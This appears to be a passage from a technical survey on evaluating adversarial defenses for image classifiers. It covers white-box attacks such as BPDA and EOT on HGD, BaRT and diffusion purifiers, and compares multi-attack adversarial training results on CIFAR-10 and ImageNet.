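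Some defenses include operations without a usable gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack these defenses. BPDA runs the real defense in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a similar, smoother function in the backward pass. If T barely changes the picture, that function can be the identity function, and the attacker's gradient becomes g(T(x)).

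Other defenses make random choices, so the gradient differs from run to run. Expectation over transformation (EOT), one of the extra attacks in Li's tests, averages the gradient over several runs at every step.

### HGD and the defense transformer

HGD makes no random choices and has usable gradients throughout, so attacking it requires neither technique. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, using HGD's released code and trained networks. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded every time.

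*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reached the same result with a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the largest budget used to train HGD. In its replication, HGD had 75% accuracy under an oblivious attack and 0% under PGD run through the whole system.

They also explain why the oblivious test missed this. An attack computed on one network works on another only if the two have similar weaknesses. Adding a denoiser such as HGD changes which pictures fool the system, even though the classifier's weights stay the same. The old attacks can therefore fail even if new ones are just as easy to find.

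The defense transformer has the same problem. Its training already backpropagates the classification error through the classifier, and an attacker can continue that calculation back to the pixels. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 for the white-box PGD attack. The table compares those results with their results under oblivious attacks, in percent.

| Defense | Attack computed on | PGD-100 | stAdv | ADef |
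|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classifier | 0.03 | 0.68 | 9.88 |
| HGD | Classifier only | 58.60 | 25.94 | 55.73 |
| HGD | Classifier and defense | 0.03 | 0.69 | 9.52 |
| Defense transformer | Classifier only | 66.55 | 59.01 | 61.76 |
| Defense transformer | Classifier and defense | 0.03 | 1.76 | 11.06 |

When the attack takes the defense into account, both defended systems do about as badly as the undefended classifier. The defense transformer's lead over HGD under stAdv shrinks from 33 points to about one. The scores of around 10% under ADef show how often this attack fails by itself, not that the defenses work, because the undefended classifier also scored 9.88%.

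Li's paper acknowledges that both methods are vulnerable and leaves the problem to future work. It still calls the defense transformer "more robust than HGD". The transformer did lead by 1.1 and 1.5 points under these deformation attacks, but HGD was slightly ahead under PGD-100 at 4/255, with 0.06% against 0.01%. These differences are too small to justify preferring either defense against an informed attacker.

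### Cropping and other random changes

Guo's team had tried and failed to attack their own input transformations, including cropping and rescaling. They credited this partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices made at test time. *Obfuscated Gradients* shows that an attacker needs to know only the range those choices come from. Applying EOT directly defeated cropping and rescaling. For total variance minimization and image quilting, which are random and also lack usable gradients, the attack combined EOT with BPDA. Guo's strongest defense had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but it fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo's team had considered. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives no separate figure for cropping.

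Another defense in the same paper randomly resizes each picture and pads it with zeros, similar to the random transformations in Li's table. Its developers had attacked it using a fixed set of 21 resizing and padding patterns, and it kept 32.8% accuracy. They considered a broader attack computationally impossible. The fixed-set attack had overfitted to its patterns, and EOT with new random draws reduced accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255. For this result, an attack counted as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

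The cropping ensemble had already done badly under PGD and I-FGSM in Li's test, so those oblivious attacks were enough to expose its weakness.

### Mixup inference

Mixup inference blends the incoming picture with other pictures, classifies each blend and averages the logits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a version in which each blend is 60% the incoming picture and 40% another picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. This blending shrinks a change of 8/255 to 4.8/255 before it reaches the classifier.

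The classifier used with mixup inference had already gone through a form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 42.5% without mixup inference. With it, the developers reported 63.4% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr's group ran 50 steps of PGD through the blending and got 43.9%, which reduced the gain from mixup inference from about 21 points to 1.4. The group thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the score further.

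The developers' adaptive attack failed because it generated several complete adversarial images and only then averaged them. Each image came from an attack that didn't work, so averaging them didn't help much. Tramèr's group averaged over the blends within every step, which made the gradient at each step steadier.

In the original paper, the oblivious and adaptive attacks did almost equally well against an adversarially trained classifier. This could have raised suspicion, because an attack that takes a defense into account should normally do much better than one that ignores it. Weak adaptive tests were common. Tramèr and his co-authors examined thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already been tested adaptively, and substantially lowered the reported accuracy of every one.

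### BaRT

BaRT applies a long series of random alterations, some of which have no usable gradient. Its developers attacked it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each alteration and using that network's gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT from details its developers supplied, because the original code was not available, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255. All attacks in this table used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and differed only in how they got the gradient. Accuracy is in percent.

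| Gradient of the alterations | Nearly all of BaRT's alterations | Only alterations with usable gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact wherever available | 25.24 | 26.06 |

The attack was weaker when it used the imitation networks than when it ignored the alterations in computing gradients. Sitawarin and his co-authors suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but cropping a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much farther. The networks were also trained on unaltered pictures, whereas in BaRT each alteration receives the output of the one before. And because the attack multiplies the gradients of all the alterations together, one bad imitation can spoil the whole result.

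BaRT's remaining 25% accuracy is probably still an overestimate. The same researchers built the strongest defense of this type that they could, choosing from 33 alterations with usable gradients and tuning their strengths. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 70.79% under ordinary EOT but only 6.34% under a stronger attack.

Ordinary EOT computes the loss separately for each random draw and then averages. The new attack averages the logits first and computes a single loss, which makes the gradient less noisy. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes alone reduced it to 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

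On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the tuned defense kept 29.91% accuracy under the new attack. An ordinary network kept 0.00%, so the random alterations provided some protection, but a network trained by Mądry's method kept 45.30%. Combining the alterations with adversarial training gave 41.30%, less than adversarial training alone.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports that BaRT keeps 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a customized white-box attack, and calls it one of the few defenses that stay robust against attacks designed for them. Sitawarin's similar figure of 29.91% is for the tuned defense, which is related to BaRT.

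### Feature denoising

Feature denoising has no randomness and nothing that blocks gradients. Xie and colleagues added four filtering blocks to the middle layers of an ImageNet classifier. For each position in a layer's output, the best version computes a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to those with similar content. The block then adds this average to the original value, so the network keeps the detail that the filter removes.

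When the whole network was trained on 30-step PGD and tested with PGD computed through the filters, at a budget of 16/255, it kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps and 42.6% under two thousand. The same network trained the same way without the filters kept 52.5% under ten steps, so the filters added 3.2 points and most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

These scores come from the developers' own tests, which used targeted attacks, each meant to produce one randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has an easier task, so accuracy under untargeted attacks would probably be lower. Some outside evidence comes from the 2018 contest, where Xie's entry labelled 50.6% of the secret pictures correctly under every one of 48 attacks, about ten points more than the runner-up.

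Other researchers have tested adversarial training more thoroughly. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defenses. Mądry's was one of two that did not depend on hiding gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Uesato's team attacked an adversarially trained network with a method that masked gradients would not stop, because it estimates gradients by making small random changes and measuring the loss. The network kept 51% accuracy, and for only 0.2% of the pictures did the method succeed where PGD had failed.

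### What is left of the ranking

The table compares Li's oblivious scores on CIFAR-10 with the best available results for attacks through each defense, in percent.

| Defense | Oblivious PGD-100 | Attack through the defense | Setting of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense transformer | 90.59 | 0.03 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
| HGD | 90.51 | 0 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
| BaRT | 82.91 | 25.24 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
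| Feature denoising | 80.77 | 42.6 | ImageNet, 16/255, targeted |
| Mixup inference | 25.89 | 43.9 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarially trained classifier |
| Cropping ensemble | 5.12 | Bypassed | ImageNet |

The scores in the second column can't be used to rank the defenses again, because the datasets, budgets and classifiers differ. Mixup inference appears to do better under the stronger attack, which can only be because the two tests used different classifiers. Still, the two defenses that scored highest against oblivious attacks have almost no robustness left, and a reasonable change of dataset or budget is unlikely to restore their lead.

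Comparing each defense with the same classifier without it is more informative. By this measure, HGD adds nothing, the defense transformer adds at most 1.2 points, mixup inference adds 1.4 and feature denoising adds 3.2. Random alterations add about 30 points to an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, though adversarial training adds more. Li's version of feature denoising may also get its robustness from adversarial training, since its clean accuracy of 82.32% is close to the 81.90% that Sitawarin's group measured for a network trained by Mądry's method.

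An informed attacker can always choose to run the oblivious attack, so accuracy under an oblivious attack is an upper limit on accuracy under a white-box attack. The low scores in Li's table are therefore more trustworthy than the high ones. HGD's 44.71% under stAdv is a real weakness, since even an attacker who knows nothing about HGD can exploit it. The defense transformer's 85.59% shows that its learned corrections generalize from noise to deformations aimed at the undefended classifier, but it is very weak evidence of security.

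### The dispute over oblivious attacks

Liao and colleagues prioritized black-box attacks because they considered white-box attacks "less likely to happen in practical systems". The premise is reasonable, since a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret.

Athalye and Carlini object to treating a black-box attacker as one who is unaware of the defense. They point out that a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in use and lack only its exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner had defined the unaware attacker as an extremely weak case to show that some defenses fail even then. Many published defenses already pass this test, so passing it is no great achievement. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

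Uesato and his co-authors take a more favorable view. Although they reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, they list HGD and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attacks, citing the 2017 contest, where attackers did not know which defenses they faced.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested an attacker between these two extremes, who lacks the weights but can send pictures to the defended system and see its outputs. The attacker labels some of the original training pictures with those outputs and trains a copy of the system on them. Because the attacker knows the copy's weights, they can run PGD or another white-box attack on it and then send the attacked pictures to the real system. Mahmood's team tried such attacks on nine defenses, including BaRT. Seven of the defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points.

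They also argue that black-box tests are necessary even after a white-box test, because gradient masking can make the white-box attack fail.

Even if Liao is right about secret weights, that doesn't justify an oblivious test. An attacker who can query the system can learn about the defense from its answers, but Li's attacks were computed once on the undefended ResNet-56 and don't use those answers. Scores near 90% therefore probably overstate how well HGD and the defense transformer would do, even with their weights kept secret. Tramèr's 2020 paper suggests treating oblivious tests as a sanity check and putting the results in an appendix.

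### Diffusion models as cleaners

Newer cleaning methods have had the same problem. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the input picture to mask the attack, then runs these steps to recover a clean picture. DiffPure, the best-known example, goes in front of an existing classifier, as HGD does.

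An exact attack has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Earlier tests therefore used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved only the intermediate images and recomputed one step at a time during backpropagation. This roughly doubles the computing time, but GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

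The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under attacks that use different gradients.

| Gradient | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Identity in place of the purifier (BPDA) | 86.08 |
| Approximation in the original DiffPure paper | 70.64 |
| DiffAttack, an earlier attack, rescored by Du's team | 61.57 |
| Exact | 42.75 |

On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier fell from the reported 40.93% to 22%. Du tested only 510 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, so the 22% could be off by about eight points in either direction. Another purifier, which repeatedly adjusts the image toward ones to which its network assigns high likelihood, had a published score of 54.90% on CIFAR-10. A version retrained to have smoother gradients scored 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact attack.

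*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA works on blurring filters and JPEG compression but not on diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression change a picture only slightly, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the identity's gradient points the attacker in the wrong direction.

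Randomness can make the scores too low or too high. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% for DiffPure, while Du and colleagues got 61.57% by running each attacked picture through the purifier 50 times. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run goes wrong, because the same picture may get the right label on most other runs. However, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test that controlled the randomness and found only 16.8%, and says researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness.

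The computation required is another obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps. The purifier kept an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD. The experiment took two days on two A100 graphics cards.

Some purifiers search for the cleaned picture by following gradients. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attack on these purifiers must also calculate how those gradients change with the picture. If the software treats them as constants, it omits this step, and the attack is no longer truly white-box.

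*FlowPure* (2025) introduces a purifier and attacks it with both BPDA and DiffHammer, which uses exact gradients. One version of FlowPure did best under these attacks, but the paper concludes that none of the methods it tested, including its own, is practically viable against an attacker with full access. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that its purifier is more robust than competing methods under 20-step BPDA. The paper describes the gradient as approximate and relies on running enough steps to make up for it. In Du's tests, even 100 steps did not make up for the approximation, since DiffPure kept 86% under 100-step BPDA and 42% under exact gradients.

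## Classifiers trained on noise, on deformations or on both

White-box attacks left HGD and the defense transformer with almost no accuracy, so they can't show how much real robustness a defense loses when its training omits deformations. Adversarially trained classifiers can, because they keep some accuracy when the attacker knows their weights. Several groups have each trained one network in several ways and tested each version on every attack. Training on noise alone gives little protection against stAdv, and training on stAdv alone gives almost none against noise. Training on both protects against both, but accuracy under noise is usually somewhat lower than with training on noise alone.

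### One training attack at a time

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, trained copies of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network on different attacks. They limited noise to the usual 8/255. Their version of stAdv kept the penalty on roughness but also limited each displacement to 1.6 pixels, or 5% of the picture's width. They also tested rotations of up to 7.5 degrees with shifts of up to 3.2 pixels. All the attacks were white-box. The table gives accuracy in percent.

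| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD noise | stAdv | Rotation and shift | Noise and stAdv combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 18.02 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 56.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 90.07 | 95.01 | 0.49 | 2.56 | 62.11 | 0.05 |
| PGD noise | 81.28 | 47.83 | 38.14 | 14.02 | 58.91 | 5.42 |
| stAdv | 83.62 | 18.33 | 0.36 | 23.90 | 71.41 | 0.07 |
| Noise and stAdv combined | 82.07 | 47.06 | 36.71 | 24.30 | 63.98 | 9.74 |

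Training on PGD noise raised accuracy under stAdv deformations from 1.75% to 14.02%. The robustness gained from training on stAdv carried over poorly to noise, raising accuracy under PGD only from zero to 0.36%, but it carried over well to other deformations. The stAdv-trained network did better than any other against rotations and shifts, which it had not been trained on.

The FGSM row looks like another case of catastrophic overfitting, with 95.01% accuracy under FGSM and 0.49% under PGD. That network also had almost no robustness to stAdv.

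Jordan and colleagues conclude that the best defense against any attack is to train on that attack alone. Their results support this for PGD noise but not for stAdv, where the network trained on both attacks scored 0.4 points higher than the one trained on stAdv alone. That difference is too small to matter, but it means that adding noise to the training did not lower the score under stAdv. Adding deformations lowered the score under noise by only 1.4 points, whereas other experiments found much larger losses.

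### The "max" and "average" losses

There are two obvious ways to train on several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set them out in 2019. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the attacks, each of which turns a training picture x into an attacked one. The "max" strategy attacks the picture in all n ways and trains only on the version with the highest loss:

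max( L(A₁(x)), L(A₂(x)), …, L(Aₙ(x)) )

The "average" strategy trains on all of them:

( L(A₁(x)) + L(A₂(x)) + … + L(Aₙ(x)) ) / n

The first corresponds to worst-case accuracy and the second to the mean over attacks. Both require running every attack on every picture, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

The CIFAR-10 experiments combined noise of up to 4/255, half the usual budget, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 test images classified correctly.

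| Training | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Worst case | Mean of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Both, average | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Both, max | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 | 72.4 |

If one network could match both specialists, and its errors under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible, its worst-case accuracy would be 71.0%. The max strategy reached 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh report that networks trained to resist several attacks usually have 5 to 10% additional error compared with specialists. Both strategies are still far better than training on one attack, which gave a worst-case accuracy below 9%.

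Their worst result was on MNIST's handwritten digits, with three kinds of noise, one limited in the maximum norm, one in L2 and one in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). The max strategy reached a worst-case accuracy of only 52.4%, partly because training led to gradient masking. Mixing attacks can therefore cause problems even when all of them are "linear".

### Why one classifier may not manage both

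Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple artificial problem, no classifier can do well against both noise and movement. The label y is +1 or −1, and each picture has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature has a value near y, with standard deviation 1/α, where α is a constant. Each weak feature has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

With α = 3 and d = 10,000, η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them has mean +300 or −300 and standard deviation 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The sign of the strong feature alone is right just as often, since its mean is +1 or −1 and its standard deviation is 1/3.

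Suppose a noise attack can change every number by 2η, or 0.06. It can move the mean of the sum from +300 to −300, which makes a classifier that uses the sum almost always wrong, but it only lowers the strong feature from about 1 to 0.94. A spatial attack leaves the sum of the weak features almost unchanged, but it can move the strong feature to another position, where a classifier that checks only the original position will miss it.

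With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong feature has 49 possible positions. If a classifier added up the values at all 49, the strong feature's contribution of 1 would be hard to detect among random variation with a standard deviation of about 7. The theorem shows that any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2, the error from guessing, minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions.

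The CIFAR-10 networks lost only a few points, so real pictures are evidently less extreme. The proof shows that a trade-off can come from the data itself, in which case a better training method would not remove it.

### A higher price with stAdv in the mixture

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a larger CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-50, on four attacks separately and together. The attacks were maximum-norm noise with a budget of 8/255, L2 noise with a budget of 1 (twice the common budget), stAdv, and a functional attack that recolors the picture. The last column gives worst-case accuracy over the four attacks, and all figures are percentages.

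| Training | Clean | Max-norm noise | L2 noise | stAdv | Recoloring | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Max-norm noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| All four, one at random | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
| All four, average | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
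| All four, max | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

The classifier trained only on noise had an accuracy of 4.8% under stAdv and 49.0% under maximum-norm noise. Training on all four attacks with the max strategy raised the first figure to 40.0% but lowered the second to 25.7%. The average strategy lost only 9.1 points under noise, but reached 20.3% under stAdv. These losses are larger than those in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, which used two attacks instead of four, a smaller noise budget, and rotations in place of stAdv.

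Choosing one attack at random for each training step takes much less computation than either strategy. But the resulting network scored 1.2% under stAdv, lower than the two networks trained on noise alone, so including an attack type in training doesn't guarantee any robustness to it.

The last two rows are for perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses none of the four attacks. It trains on the worst change within a limit on LPIPS, a distance meant to reflect how different two pictures look. LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between the normalized layer outputs a network produces for the two pictures. The network can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as AlexNet. With AlexNet, PAT did better under stAdv than the stAdv specialist, though its clean accuracy was almost 15 points lower.

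PAT never trains on stAdv explicitly, but its training attack exposes many of the same weaknesses. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every picture vulnerable to stAdv was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. A good stAdv score is therefore weaker evidence of generalization for PAT than for a defense trained only on noise.

Later papers often reuse this matrix. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reprints part of it correctly, but its row for training "with all" covers only the max strategy. From that row alone, a reader would think that training on all the attacks lowers accuracy under maximum-norm noise by 23 points, when the average strategy lowered it by nine.

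AToP is a cleaning method trained much like the defenses in Li's ImageNet test. It covers parts of the image and adds random noise, then uses an image generator to restore what is missing. Lin's team fine-tuned the generator only on images attacked with FGSM and kept the classifier frozen. They report 71.2% accuracy under maximum-norm noise and 56.4% under stAdv, both higher than any adversarially trained network in their comparison. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, scores slightly lower, at 70.0% and 55.0%.

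These scores may well drop under a stronger attack. When Du's team attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, its score under noise fell 28 points below the published one, which was similar to those here. In some of their other tests, Lin and colleagues used the weakest attack in Du's comparison, BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier. AToP's lead over DiffPure under stAdv is also only about seven images out of 512.

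### Noise and deformation in the same picture

Worst-case accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one attack for each picture. Jordan's combined attack instead changes the same picture in both ways:

x′ = W(x + δ; V)

Here δ is the noise, V is the displacement field, and W moves the pixels. Each step of the attack updates δ and V together, each within its own full budget. Setting V to zero gives the noise attack, and setting δ to zero gives stAdv, so the combined attack can produce any image that either attack can produce alone.

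The combined attack can also do more than noise or displacement alone, because noise works in even areas and displacement works along sharp edges. Jordan's group proved that for a picture with both low-contrast and high-contrast areas, the combined attack can produce pictures that neither attack can produce alone. Because it optimizes the two changes together, it can choose noise that still works after the pixels have moved.

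The network trained on this combined attack kept 36.71% accuracy under noise and 24.30% under stAdv, but only 9.74% under the combination. Part of the drop comes from using two full budgets. But when Jordan's team halved both, to 4/255 and 0.8 pixels, the network still kept only 28.20%, compared with 36.09% under the full noise budget alone in the same experiment. The halved combination was therefore stronger than pure noise, and by its average LPIPS distance it was also slightly less visible.

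Tramèr and Boneh divided a single budget between the attacks. The attacker may use up to a share β of the movement limit and 1 − β of the noise limit, and can choose a different β for each picture. With β = 0.4, for example, a noise limit of 4/255 becomes 2.4/255 and a movement limit of three pixels becomes 1.2.

Their max-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose either noise or movement, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. For a network trained on maximum-norm and L1 noise, mixing those two lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This matches their proof for linear classifiers, where mixing noise with movement can beat the better of the two attacks, but mixing two kinds of noise never does. The effects of the noises add up, so a weighted average of them can't exceed the larger one.

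A test like Li's, which applies noise and deformation separately, can therefore overestimate robustness even if it takes the worst attack for each picture.

### Choosing comparable budgets

The results in any matrix of this kind depend on the attack budgets. If the deformations were very strong and the noise very weak, a noise-trained network would seem to generalize badly however good it was. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested each type of attack at six or seven budgets, which made 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, using maximum-norm, L2 and L1 noise, a smooth "elastic" deformation similar to stAdv, and an attack that changes the numbers in which JPEG compression stores a picture.

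They propose two rules for choosing the range. Training at the smallest budget should give about the same clean accuracy as ordinary training. The largest budget should either substantially reduce accuracy in adversarial training or change pictures enough to confuse people. When they deliberately cut the range unevenly, the elastic and L1 attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

Training on elastic deformations with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under elastic attacks of that size and lowered it under all the other attacks. This held across the whole range, so one badly chosen budget can't explain it. The finding is stronger than Jordan's, where training on stAdv hardly changed accuracy under noise rather than lowering it.

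Kang and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on L2 noise were slightly less robust to maximum-norm noise than those trained on maximum-norm noise, but more robust to everything else, including deformations.

Laidlaw's group matched budgets by asking people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original picture and an attacked one for a second each, in random order, and said whether they were the same. The team used the share who answered "different" to measure how visible an attack was, and chose budgets that made noise and deformation about equally visible. This only partly answers how much noise equals half a pixel of displacement, because the result holds for these pictures, shown for one second, and people could probably notice more with more time.

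At these matched budgets, again on 100 classes of ImageNet, the classifier trained on maximum-norm noise had 4.6% accuracy under stAdv, and the one trained on L2 noise had 22.8%. The classifier trained on stAdv had 65.3% accuracy under stAdv, but only 2.6% under maximum-norm noise and 1.2% under L2 noise. Mismatched budgets alone therefore do not explain the poor transfer on CIFAR-10.

### No neutral set of training attacks

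Suppose two papers test the same method on the same CIFAR-10 network, but one trains on maximum-norm noise and the other on all four of Laidlaw's attacks with the max strategy. The first would report 49.0% under noise and 4.8% under stAdv, and the second would report 25.7% and 40.0%. Only the training attacks differ, but readers could easily conclude that the papers describe two methods with different strengths.

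Withholding deformations from training, as Li and colleagues did, lets each defense specialize in noise, so its noise scores are probably higher than they would be if it also had to handle deformations. Including deformations requires a choice between the average and max strategies, which can matter as much as the choice of attacks. The type of noise used in training also matters. In Laidlaw's ImageNet test, L2 training carried over to stAdv almost five times as well as maximum-norm training.

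Both choices are legitimate, since withholding deformations from training measures how a defense copes with something new, while including them measures how well it handles a known mixture. The most informative comparison would train every defense both ways and report the full matrix of results. For HGD, a second row with stAdv in the training set would show whether it can learn to repair deformations and how far its 90% under noise would drop.

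The results above come from white-box attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, so they give only a rough idea of what that row would contain. They also aren't comparable to the defense transformer's 85.59% under stAdv, which came from an oblivious attack.

### Recent methods for mixed attacks

Two recent methods train on a mixture of attacks but try to reduce the conflict between them. *TaFD*, by Xie, He and Fang (2026), uses different parts of the network for different attacks (a different Xie led the work on feature denoising). It relies on attacks leaving different traces in a picture's frequency spectrum, which separates fine detail from broad areas of colour. Noise mostly changes the fine detail, whereas colour attacks shift the broad areas.

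During training, TaFD groups the attack types by their typical spectra and trains a small classifier to recognize the groups. Some layers of the main network contain a separate "expert" for each group. For each picture, the small classifier predicts the group and those layers use the matching expert, so a colour attack doesn't alter the weights that handle noise. All groups share the other layers.

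One experiment used the same five attack types for training and testing: maximum-norm noise, L2 noise, stAdv, a colour attack called ACE, and GPGD, which searches among images that a generative model can produce. The training attacks took ten steps, and the noise attacks in the test took 100. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Mean of attacks | Clean | Max-norm noise | L2 noise | stAdv | ACE | GPGD |
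|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategy | 47.9 | 92.1 | 19.5 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| MNG | 44.9 | 82.8 | 39.9 | 65.5 | 20.4 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| RAMP | 40.1 | 94.0 | 19.6 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 60.3 |
| PUAT | 23.2 | 79.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 31.5 |
| FACE | 2.9 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| TaFD | 53.6 | 93.5 | 33.3 | 51.0 | 41.1 | 67.5 | 75.3 |

TaFD has the highest mean accuracy and the highest minimum, 33.3%. It gains most under maximum-norm noise and the colour attack, but is only half a point ahead of the average strategy under stAdv. MNG, an earlier method for joint training, does better under both kinds of noise but half as well under stAdv, so its ranking depends on how much weight each attack gets. The paper summarizes the results by their mean. Accuracy against the worst of the five attacks for each image could be well below 33.3%.

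PUAT and FACE kept their own training procedures because their designs don't fit this kind of joint training. They scored 3.6% and 0.0% under stAdv without having trained on the mixture, while TaFD had trained on it. Li's protocol was meant to prevent this imbalance. The comparison with the average strategy, MNG and RAMP is fairer, since all three trained on the same attacks as TaFD.

An attacker might also try to send a picture to the wrong expert. Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with noise and colour attacks, adding a term that rewards fooling the small classifier. The attack fooled it more often, but the whole system's accuracy didn't fall. They suggest that a noise attack disguised as a colour attack loses much of its strength. Alternatively, the extra term may simply have made the attack worse at its main task. The switch between experts has no usable gradient, so the attacks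 used BPDA with a smooth substitute. A better substitute might do more damage. Jordan's combined attack would be another useful test, since a picture with both noise and displaced pixels doesn't clearly belong to one group.

The other method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), tries to reduce the computation needed to train on many attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 attack types: three kinds of noise and 18 others, including elastic deformation, blur, fog and JPEG changes. They started from a network already trained on noise and fine-tuned it for ten epochs, using one attack type per training step. CAS favors types whose recent use has lowered the loss, both under that attack and under the others, and gives a bonus to types it has rarely used.

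In the CIFAR-10 test, each kind of noise had a weight of six and every other attack had a weight of one, so the two groups counted equally. Training and testing used the same 21 attack types. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Other attacks (%) | Weighted mean (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | 33.51 | 0 |
| One attack at random | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
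| All attacks, average | 84.56 | 53.47 | 49.46 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, PCGrad | 84.44 | 53.78 | 50.36 | 52.07 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 2,408 |

CAS scores within 0.3 points of PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients before combining them, and takes about a twentieth of the time. Most of the speedup comes from using one attack per step. The way CAS chooses that attack adds little to the weighted mean, since it beats random choice by only 0.4 points, about as much as its score varies between runs.

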